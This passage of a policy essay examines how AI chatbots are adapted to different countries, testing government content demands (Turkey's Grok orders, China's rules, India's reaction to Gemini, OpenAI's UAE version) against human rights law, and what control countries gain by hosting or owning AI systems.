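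The three could still disagree about who should provide the care, so an overlapping consensus may rule out the worst answers without choosing between the rest. Another difficulty is that Rawls developed the idea for citizens of a democracy, who already share institutions. For relations between peoples, he later relied on a shorter list of urgent rights. Gabriel also discussed choosing principles without knowing one's place in the world, and combining people's views by voting. Voting produces a result even without consensus, but a worldwide vote would bring back the pooling problem.

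### Asking the public

Developers have begun to ask people directly how models should behave. When OpenAI published the first draft of its model specification in May 2024, it invited public comments for two weeks, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Anyone could respond, but such invitations mostly reach people who already follow AI companies.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50, but about a third lived in the United States and all had to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the specification, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content,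 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. One concern was that a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation, a risk participants had no reason to consider because they judged one conversation at a time.

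The exercise influenced the specification but gave participants no power over it. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers, so participants could only rank those answers and explain what they disliked. OpenAI looked for shared preferences, which left the deepest disagreements unaddressed. It acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants and that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process.

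Citizens' assemblies would give the public a larger role. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a proposal called Public Constitutional AI, in which members of the public help write the principles that AI systems must follow. Participants could discuss the trade-offs. But an assembly in one country would have no better claim than a company to write the rules for another country.

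### Nations, minorities and individuals

Most of these methods sort people by country, but countries are not the same as cultures. Languages and religions cross borders, and people in one country can have very different values, as Meta found in all five countries it surveyed. Yao and colleagues therefore looked at ethnic groups within Singapore as well as whole countries.

Defenders of national data reply that it is meant to describe general tendencies in a population, not each person. There is good evidence that such tendencies exist. In *PLURAL*, a simple statistical model could tell which of five countries a person came from with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But the model used the person's answers to the whole survey, and many small differences can add up to identify a country even if answers to any one question overlap heavily between countries. Knowing that someone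 is Indian therefore reveals much less about her view of care homes than the 89.4% might suggest.

A national average can also erase minority views, and common measures of accuracy may barely reflect the loss. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it removes the view of one person in ten. Dividing the population into smaller groups helps only up to a point, because each group has fewer respondents and chance differences start to look like cultural ones.

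Developers can instead change what they optimise for. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes MaxMin-RLHF, a method that learns several groups' preferences separately. As the name suggests, it is meant to raise the satisfaction of the group the model serves worst. This protects small groups from being outvoted, but it could also give a small group with extreme demands a lot of influence. The shared principles would still have to limit that influence.

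Stereotypes can be mistaken for respect, as they were in the advice to Japanese users. A model that mentions filial piety to every Chinese user may seem culturally sensitive to a developer in California but patronising to the user. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer in much the same way. If a model still gives different answers for each group, those differences aren't real. This is a good test because a model can't pass it just by changing its answers when a country is named.

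Finally, a user may reject the values of the country she lives in. If a woman in Delhi asks for help comparing care homes, her request is more relevant than any survey of Indians. The model should help her compare them and, if it would help her plan, could mention that relatives may object. Local norms are useful as information about the people around her, but they shouldn't override what she has said she wants.

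She has less freedom when a public system decides whether her mother gets a subsidised place, because the same rule has to apply to everyone. But the city can ask her whether anyone at home can provide care. It should not let the system infer the answer from her religion or surname.

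## Testing government demands against human rights law

Governments also want to influence how AI systems adapt to their countries. A government might ask a developer to block insults to the president, avoid mentioning a massacre, or describe a border dispute from the government's point of view. The developer has to decide which demands to accept, and can test them against human rights law, which most governments have already agreed to.

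The developer first finds out who is making the demand, under which law, and exactly what it asks for. It then checks the demand against the rules on when a state may restrict expression. If the demand passes, the developer complies. Otherwise, it can narrow the demand, comply but tell users what is missing, refuse, or withdraw from the country.

The right at stake belongs to people rather than to the chatbot they use. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A student in Ankara who asks a chatbot about a corruption case is seeking information, and if she posts the answer, she is imparting it.

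### Universal rights and cultural differences

In paragraph 5 of the Vienna Declaration (1993), 171 states agreed that all human rights are universal. They also agreed to bear in mind national and regional differences in history, culture and religion, but said that every state must protect all human rights whatever its political, economic or cultural system. Culture can therefore affect how a state protects a right, but it doesn't excuse the state from protecting it.

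UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions is just as firm on human rights, even though it exists to protect cultural differences. Article 2(1) makes human rights a condition of cultural diversity and forbids anyone to invoke the convention to infringe them. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. It has ratified this convention, however, so its officials can't use the convention to justify censorship.

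*Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) shows how much discretion states have, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation. Richard Handyside published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex. English courts convicted him of obscenity and ordered police to destroy the copies they had seized, although the book circulated freely in many other European countries. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It reasoned that Europe had no uniform idea of morals, and that national authorities knew their own society better than international judges did.

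The same judgment protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and the Court kept the final say for itself. In later cases it gave states much less room to restrict political speech than to protect morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, rejects the margin altogether for freedom of expression. A developer can't claim the margin because it belongs to states that answer to a court. But a developer could borrow the Court's distinction between political speech and morals by deferring more to a government on sex education for children than on criticism of ministers.

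Relativists object that human rights standards are themselves foreign to much of the world. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned that a universal declaration of rights might contain only the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the UN adopted the declaration a year later. In the 1990s, leaders in Singapore and Malaysia argued that Asian societies put order and community ahead of individual liberty. On this view, a Californian company that tests Thai law against human rights standards is judging it by Western values.

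People from outside the West helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its main drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings". Thailand chose to join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1996. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that Asian traditions contain plenty of support for freedom and tolerance, and that the people invoking "Asian values" were often defending authoritarian governments. Relativism is also hard to use in defense of censorship, because if it is wrong to impose one group's values on another, a government shouldn't impose its values on its own dissenters.

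The objection still has some force on details. The Human Rights Committee's 18 experts issue interpretations that aren't strictly binding, and people who believe in free speech disagree about pornography and blasphemy. A developer can be more confident in rejecting a demand that protects a ruler than one that protects something many ordinary people hold sacred.

### The three-part test

Article 19(3) of the Covenant allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction meets three conditions:

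- **Legality.** A public law must impose the restriction, precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The list is closed, so sparing a government embarrassment doesn't count.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must actually serve its aim, intrude as little as possible, and not do more harm than the aim justifies.

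Two common demands come out very differently.

| Condition | Ban on insulting a ruler | Ban on inciting violence |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Doubtful, because "insult" can cover almost any criticism | Passes if the law defines incitement; a bare ban on "extremism" would not |
| Legitimate aim | Protecting a person's reputation qualifies; protecting an office from criticism doesn't | Passes, since it protects public order and the people in danger |
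| Necessity and proportionality | Fails, because ordinary defamation law already protects rulers | Passes if the speech is likely to lead to violence and the ban covers little else |
| Developer's response | Refuse, or narrow the restriction, disclose it and challenge it | Comply |

A king has a reputation like anyone else, and a court could award him damages for a false claim that he stole money. A lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting him a special offence, mainly adds protection against mockery and criticism. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 (2011) specifically expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws.

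Even the European Court of Human Rights, which developed the margin of appreciation, has found that Turkey's Article 299 conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights. *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) concerned a man who received a suspended prison sentence for sharing a caricature and a photograph of President Erdoğan on Facebook. The court ruled that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression and told it to bring Article 299 into line with the Convention. A developer who resists a demand based on that article is therefore applying a standard that Turkey accepted by treaty.

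Incitement is different because Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. UN experts drew up the Rabat Plan of Action (2012) to separate incitement from speech that is merely hateful. Its criteria are the context, the speaker's position and intent, the content, the reach of the speech and the likelihood of harm.

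A chatbot can read a request but usually has to guess who is asking and why. Someone who asks for a radio script urging listeners to kill their neighbours could be organising violence or writing a novel. A sensible rule would stop the model from writing a script that is ready to broadcast, but let it explain how Rwandan radio encouraged the 1994 genocide. Governments also stretch the word "incitement" to cover peaceful protest, so the developer has to look at what the demand would block rather than the name of the law.

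### When local law conflicts with human rights

A demand can fail this test and still be valid law in the country concerned. Under Principle 23 of the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate, and look for ways to honour human rights principles when the two conflict. According to the official commentary, a company that can't meet this responsibility in full should do so as far as circumstances allow, and be able to show what it tried.

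The principle does not call for companies to break the law, but a legal requirement isn't a full defence under it either. Companies are also expected to treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. An AI developer that hands over a dissident's chat history could contribute to similar harm.

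These responsibilities don't depend on which treaties the host state has joined. The United Arab Emirates is not a party to the Covenant, but the Guiding Principles include the Covenant in the minimum standard for companies everywhere.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of technology companies, human rights organisations, investors and academics founded in 2008, has made this testing a routine procedure. Its member companies, which include Google, Microsoft and Meta, commit to asking governments to put demands in writing and state their legal basis, interpreting those demands narrowly, and seeking changes or going to court when a demand seems unlawful.

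Suppose a ministry emails a developer that its chatbot "must stop insulting the president". Under the Global Network Initiative's approach, the developer would ask which law the ministry relies on and whether it has the power to give the order. If the order is valid, the developer would read "insulting" to mean only the offence in the statute, so the chatbot could still discuss the president's biography and news about his finances. The developer would apply the restriction only in that country, tell users about it, and appeal if it could.

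Complying narrowly with a government demand is harder for a chatbot developer than for a social network. A court can identify a post by its address, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the developer has to predict which future answers would break the law. A filter that catches every insult will also catch some legitimate criticism. The developer should therefore test the filter on lawful questions close to the banned subject and loosen it if it blocks too many of them.

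### OpenAI's localisation policy

*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* is OpenAI's public statement of how far it will adapt ChatGPT for a country. It is part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of projects with countries or regions. When the programme began, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called the amount of customisation one of the big questions, since it could affect whether a country chose American or Chinese AI.

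OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets some limits that apply wherever its models are deployed. Nobody may use the models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI also says that in consumer products such as ChatGPT, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires an omission, each affected answer will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the omitted content. ChatGPT will also identify any information that it adds.

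Much localisation raises no such problem. The policy's example is a pilot in Estonia, where a version of ChatGPT for students follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

Disclosure is an improvement on the silent refusals that keep appearing in tests. A user who learns that the law has removed something can look for it elsewhere and blame the government instead of the AI system. But the policy doesn't specify what OpenAI would do if a law also prohibited the notice, and a government that bans criticism might well want to hide the ban.

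The promise about facts is also hard to reconcile with legal omissions. If ChatGPT leaves out every corruption allegation against a ruler, each remaining sentence may be true, but the balance has clearly changed. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) addressed this openly, saying that localisation should never override its binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy leaves out this exception but still provides for omissions that the law requires, so the exception presumably survives in practice.

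How much protection people get depends on the product they use.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Other firms' products and organisations' subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Applies | Applies |
| Localisation leaves the substance and balance of facts alone | Applies, with legal omissions | Encouraged, not required |
| Users learn what the law has removed | Applies to each answer | Encouraged, not required |

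The right-hand column follows from the October 2025 text, which encourages but doesn't require outside developers and administrators of organisations' subscriptions to follow the consumer principles. A ministry that buys ChatGPT for its staff, or builds a public service on OpenAI's models, could therefore have far more freedom than the headline promise suggests.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its guidance now follows five underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Less changed for government demands than the new structure implies. A line-by-line comparison by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the limits on every deployment unchanged. The model should still approach questions objectively, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users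 and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

This rule protects a Turkish user from getting pro-government answers just because she writes in Turkish, but not if the deployer is a government that explicitly asks for its own perspective. OpenAI also promised in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages, its own hidden instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

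Another change to the Model Spec could matter more. As thezvi notes with disapproval, its description of the rules that nobody can override now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". Few people would object if this meant only laws against fraud, but if a lèse-majesté law also counts as applicable, the wording could give a censor's demand the highest priority in the system. Human rights law would treat these two laws very differently, and the Model Spec would be clearer if it did too.

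All of this describes what OpenAI intends. The company said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, Semafor reported on a case that would test it (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. The companies planned to post-train it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it might also restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

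OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for government use. The claim about its political line comes from a single unnamed source, who described what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI had agreed to. The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, which would be adjusted where Emirati law prohibits content and would notify users when that happens. Albergotti gives the example of a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content and is told that the request violates local law.

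So the plan could comply with OpenAI's policy, because the promise about facts covers consumer products and this version is for a government. Whether that is acceptable depends on who uses the model. A ministry is entitled to a tool that drafts press releases from its point of view, just as it can tell its press officers what to write. But if the same model answered residents' questions about their rights, they might mistake the government's view for that of an independent source. The limits that apply everywhere would prohibit this second use only if OpenAI regarded the slant as manipulation or as eroding civic participation.

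OpenAI also has reasons not to upset this customer. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. These ties don't prove that OpenAI gave in to demands about content, but they are a good reason for someone outside the company to check.

It isn't publicly known what has happened to the special version since. In early November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four new agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education. One is a five-year deal with Inception42, a G42 company, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that in the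 first pilot, AI will help with regulatory checks on food imports, and officials will keep the final decision.

Two days later, an OpenAI policy lead described the partnership at length in *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), an article from the state news agency WAM. He talked about energy, investment and staff training but did not mention a localised ChatGPT. OpenAI and G42 may have dropped the localised version, made it part of the new agreements or started using it inside the government without an announcement. By early December, no public report appeared to establish which of these had happened, and no outsider had published a test of its answers.

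### Other developers' rules

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it can't help with even if a business customer instructs otherwise, though it need not say why. Users learn less than they would under OpenAI's policy, but the rule also covers products that other companies build. Claude should also be even-handed on political questions by default and refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could fall outside it, much as the UAE version may fall outside OpenAI's promise about facts.

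Google's AI principles refer to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and the company publishes figures on governments' requests to remove content. Its guidelines for the Gemini app favour a balanced range of views on political subjects unless the user asks for one side. Meta has committed to the UN's Guiding Principles, but anyone can download its Llama models and run them under different rules, so a government can train a version that complies with its demands without Meta's help.

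X, the social network where many people use Grok, has described how it handles government demands during disputes over them. In August 2026 it restricted an account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the detained mayor of Istanbul and a rival to President Erdoğan, on a Turkish court's order. X published the order and challenged it in court, according to Free Press Journal's *Turkey Orders X To Restrict Account Of Erdogan Rival Ekrem Imamoglu* (2026). This is close to what the GNI recommends, although the account belonged to a person, not a chatbot.

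OpenAI's policy is the most specific of these on what localisation may change. None of the companies' published rules for their chatbots covers the whole procedure, from receiving a demand to deciding whether to leave the country, so users can't check whether a company treated a powerful government the same as a weak one.

### China's content rules

China regulates chatbots' political content more directly than any other large country. Its Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

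A Chinese technical standard issued in 2024 required developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. Developers also needed 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. A model therefore has to answer questions about the political system in ways the authorities will tolerate, rather than refusing them all.

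Several of these rules fail the three-part test. "Harming the country's image" is too vague for anyone to know what it covers, and loyalty to official values isn't one of the legitimate aims. The same document's rules against discrimination and privacy violations are much easier to justify.

Newer Chinese proposals are similarly mixed. *Çin’den Yapay Zekâ Destekli Siber Zorbalığa Karşı Yeni Yasal Düzenleme* (Özenen, 2026) describes a draft law of July 2026 that would make platforms trace, remove and report AI-generated harassment, with fines of up to 10 million yuan. Protecting people from harassment is a legitimate aim, but the draft would also make platforms verify users' real identities, which could deter critics as well as bullies. A developer could accept the harassment rules while resisting identity verification.

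### Turkey's orders on Grok

Besides the July 2025 order against Grok's alleged insults, Turkish courts blocked at least 12 other Grok posts on grounds of national security and public order between February 2025 and August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. The posts concerned allegations about officials and people connected to them, such as a claim that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without the required exam. Another set dealt with alleged stock market manipulation, and the most recent posts dealt with fake diplomas.

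Some of the allegations may be false, and if so, the people accused could have a claim for defamation. But the stated aim of the restriction is to protect national security. The Covenant permits restrictions for that purpose, but it is hard to see how a story about an exam threatens national security.

In September 2025 a court went further and ordered a block on Grok's entire account, but the order has not been enforced. Enforcing it would block answers about football and homework along with the disputed ones, which would clearly be disproportionate. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that stopping AI systems from responding on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship, because it blocks answers before anyone asks the question.

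A Turkish block in January 2026 is easier to defend. It covered images users had made by telling Grok to put people, especially politicians, in bikinis, as Haber3's *X'teki ''Hey Grok fotoğraftaki kişiye bikini giydir'' komutları engellendi* reports. X hid the images in Turkey. Politicians have to put up with criticism, but a fake sexualised picture contributes little to public debate and violates the privacy of the person in it. Because the same government can make both good and bad demands about the same chatbot, the developer should test each demand separately, whichever government makes it.

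A newer law, Law No. 7590, makes proper testing difficult. It lets an agency that reports to the presidency order emergency measures against internet companies, which must comply within two hours. The agency has 24 hours to submit its decision to a judge, who has another 48 hours to rule. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey gives presidential cybersecurity agency power to order internet measures*, the law does not define what the measures can include. A power that broad fails the legality condition whatever its aim, and a company can't do a serious legal review in two hours.

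The number of orders is also a problem, because it takes lawyers to read each one narrowly, and a government can overwhelm them by sending more. Between September and November 2026, Turkish authorities issued nearly 5,000 blocking orders against X accounts, more than in the previous decade, according to bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026). Journalists and LGBTI+ groups were among the targets.

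### India's reaction to Gemini

Governments can put pressure on AI companies without issuing an order. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but it was more evasive about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, said on X that the answer violated India's IT rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might not always be reliable on politics.

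On 1 March India's IT ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models in the country. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after an outcry from start-ups and others. Google meanwhile limited Gemini's answers about elections in India and applied similar limits in other countries.

Chandrasekhar had a fair complaint about consistency if Gemini applied a looser standard to Modi. Google could have addressed it by giving equally informative answers about all three leaders. But a minister's post isn't a law, and Article 19 protects political speech such as reporting experts' criticism of a prime minister. Google instead answered fewer questions, which avoided further trouble but left users with less information, and no court had to decide whether the original answer was illegal.

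### Contested measures in the EU and the US

Democracies with strong courts also make demands that people reasonably dispute. Poland complained to the European Commission about Grok's abusive answers, and a Commission spokesman replied that X must assess and reduce such risks under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026). Supporters consider this measured because the act regulates a company's precautions instead of listing forbidden opinions. Critics, including American officials, call it censorship. The act lets companies challenge the Commission in court, which is a real safeguard. But a company facing a large fine for failing to reduce a vaguely defined risk may remove lawful speech to be safe, so the legality condition deserves attention here too.

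In the United States, the constitution prevents the government from ordering developers to remove most political content from a chatbot. The government has instead used its position as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. As with the UAE's version, a government may decide what its own staff use, but a developer might change the model for everyone to keep one large customer.

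American authorities have also restricted who can use a model. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Anthropic said the department had cited only a vague risk that someone could compromise the models. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns, but Anthropic complied. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

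National security is a legitimate aim, and a model that helps people attack computers could threaten it. But restricting access by nationality is a crude way to protect national security, because the order shut out a Canadian nurse in Ohio and did nothing about an American criminal. Outsiders can't say whether the restriction was necessary, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing down the danger and the department may have had evidence that it didn't share. Under the Covenant, the government has to show that the restriction was necessary.

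### Staying with restrictions or leaving

When a demand fails the test and the government insists, the developer has to choose between complying under protest and risking its presence in the country. X defended staying in August 2026, saying that ignoring an order can lead Turkey to slow down the whole platform and that keeping it available supports free expression. Turkish authorities had already slowed X and other services for about 42 hours after İmamoğlu's detention in March 2025.

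Complying while appealing works only if the courts eventually rule. X's challenge to a similar order of May 2025 was still before Turkey's Constitutional Court more than a year later, and the account stayed restricted. Refusing an order evidently doesn't always get the whole platform blocked. X has left some orders unenforced, including one from 2025 against the news site bianet. After a new order on 30 September 2026, bianet (2026) reported that its account was still accessible, although X had blocked the accounts of some journalists named alongside it.

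Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 after it refused to remove passages about the Turkish state's alleged links to extremist groups in Syria. In December 2019 the Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and readers regained access to the uncensored encyclopedia the next month, after almost three years without it. A company with shareholders might not have waited that long, and the court might not rule the same way today.

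Google fared worse in China. From 2006 it ran a censored search engine there and told users when it had removed results. In 2010, after hackers attacked the company and targeted activists' email accounts, it stopped censoring and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. The authorities filtered that site and later blocked it. Chinese users were left with domestic search engines that censored more, and Google lost the little influence it had.

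Leaving a market may hurt users less now than it did then. Albergotti argues that governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, because people can run open models on their own devices, even phones. That helps people with some technical skill, but most others will use whatever chatbot is easiest to reach, which in a censored market is probably a government-approved one.

Under the Guiding Principles, companies decide whether to stay in a country, but they should consider the harm of leaving as well as the harm of staying. If the law bars ChatGPT from discussing a few subjects but lets it tell users so, users are probably better off with ChatGPT than without it. The case for staying is much weaker if the government forbids ChatGPT to disclose the restriction, because users will mistake censored answers for complete ones. If the government demands false statements or the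 names of people who ask about protests, the developer should refuse and accept being blocked.

A developer can make it easier to refuse government demands by preparing before it enters a market. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local employees. A company with no staff or user records in the country is less exposed to such pressure.

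## What control a country gains by hosting or owning the system

If a developer keeps its staff and servers out of a country, that country's government has little say over a system its people may rely on. When the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models in June 2026, a hospital in another country could have lost a tool because of a decision its government had no part in.

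Many governments want AI sovereignty, or control over the AI they depend on. A country can have only part of this control, because different parties can control the data, computing, model weights, updates, behaviour rules and daily operation.

### The layers of control

A country doesn't necessarily control the data stored within its borders. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, a legal requirement to store data locally, from data sovereignty, which also requires control of the technology that stores and processes the data. For example, an engineer abroad may be able to read a health ministry's records even if they are stored in a data centre in the capital.

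Computing means chips, data centres and the cloud software that runs on them. No country controls all of this. According to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, Taiwanese companies make 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has 90% of the market for the lithography machines that chipmakers rely on. An export ban stops a country from buying more chips, but the ones it already has keep working. By contrast, a foreign company can cut off an online service immediately.

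A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and train it further without the developer's involvement. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for others to download.

Updates matter because they can change how a model behaves, so one that suits a country today may not suit it next year. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, training on user feedback and connections to outside services can gradually make a home-grown system dependent on foreigners. The behaviour rules include the model specification, system prompt and filters. Daily operation covers who holds the administrators' accounts, who reads the logs and who can suspend the service.

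The table shows who usually controls each layer under four arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Layer | Foreign service over the internet | Foreign model hosted in the country | Open-weight model run locally | Nationally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: who can read it | The developer, and its home government through legal orders | The local operator, and the developer if it keeps access | The local operator | The local operator |
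| Computing: where it is | Usually abroad | In the country, usually on foreign chips | In the country, usually on foreign chips | In the country, usually on foreign chips |
| Weights: who can inspect them | The developer | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | The national developer, and others if it publishes them |
| Updates: who decides | The developer | The developer, sometimes by agreement | The local operator | The national developer |
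| Behaviour rules: who can change the model's values | The developer; customers within its limits | The developer; the host government by agreement | The local operator, through further training | The national developer, often under government influence |
| Daily operation: who can switch it off | The developer or its home government; the host state can block access | The developer, the local operator or the host state | The local operator or the host state | The local operator or the host state |

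Hosting a foreign model gives a state only limited control over it. Abu Dhabi's national oil company will run OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE, Free Press Journal reports. The UAE gains enforcement jurisdiction over the building, so its police could seize the servers, which they could not do if the servers were in Texas. But hosting doesn't give the state a right to inspect the model or change its values.

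Open weights give a country much more control, but they seldom reveal what text a model learned from. A ministry that downloads a model can test it for bias, though it may never find out whether foreign state media caused that bias.

### What suppliers sell and keep

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI now sell governments products under the name "sovereignty". Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed these products in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and concluded that they often change how a country depends on the suppliers without ending that dependence.

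Cloud companies offer several degrees of local control. At the lowest, the American company runs the cloud but adds technical protections. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere, so they can make their data unreadable to Microsoft. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to challenge any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that American law still applies to these services.

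A local company can instead run the cloud using American technology. In France, S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence company Thales, does this with Google's cloud. The aim is to shield data from the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. AWS has built a separate European cloud staffed by EU residents, but AWS still owns it, so it offers weaker protection against these demands.

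The strictest option is a cloud disconnected from the supplier's global network, and sometimes from the internet. Its customers are mostly defence and security agencies. Many of these systems are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how disconnected they are.

Nvidia sells countries their own "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, along with software and open-weight models. By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues had found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported such projects. A country that owns the machines doesn't need Nvidia's permission for each use, but switching to another chipmaker's products could mean rewriting a lot of code. US restrictions on exports of Nvidia's chips can also delay projects, as they did with Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

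OpenAI, which sells access to its models, launched OpenAI for Countries with an offer to help governments build data centres, give citizens a customised ChatGPT and raise a start-up fund (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in the company's Stargate infrastructure project, and so support what OpenAI called "continued US-led AI leadership". Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives by June 2026. About half involved Stargate, and six were only about education. Countries short of money may offer data instead, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language.

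OpenAI keeps control of the models. In its security statement for the programme, OpenAI says nobody may access its models without its direct approval. It also assesses the risks before each new deployment, because some advanced models may be unsafe to deploy in certain places, and it consults US export control officials. These are sensible precautions against theft and misuse, but they mean a country could help pay for a data centre and still not get the newest model. OpenAI can also change its plans, as it did when it shelved Stargate UK.

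The agreement with Chile in November 2026 is more modest. According to OpenAI, it covers training for civil servants, advice on using AI in a ministry and support for start-ups, and it doesn't commit anyone to invest or buy anything. A US government export programme supports it. Chile will keep whatever skills its officials learn, but the agreement itself doesn't give Chile control of any layer.

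HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors consults for Google. The brief's criticism of those companies is more credible because it goes against the funders' interests. Its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers deserves more scrutiny, although the supply chain for chips supports it.

### Is partial control worth having?

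At a 2025 conference, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, asked how a country could be sovereign if a foreign firm operates the system for it, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote, compares today's agreements with the oil concessions of the twentieth century. Those concessions gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, and the companies' control over it challenged the authority of the states that granted the concessions.

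The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies went abroad to get a resource, while AI companies present themselves as providing one, which can hide what they take in return, such as data. A country also can't move its oil fields, but it can change AI suppliers if its contracts let it take its data and its own software with it. Governments should negotiate those terms before signing, when they have the most bargaining power.

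In its localisation policy, OpenAI says that only a small number of countries can develop frontier models (the most capable available) and that others need to adapt the best existing systems. OpenAI profits if governments believe this, but Meinhardt and colleagues also call self-sufficiency practically impossible.

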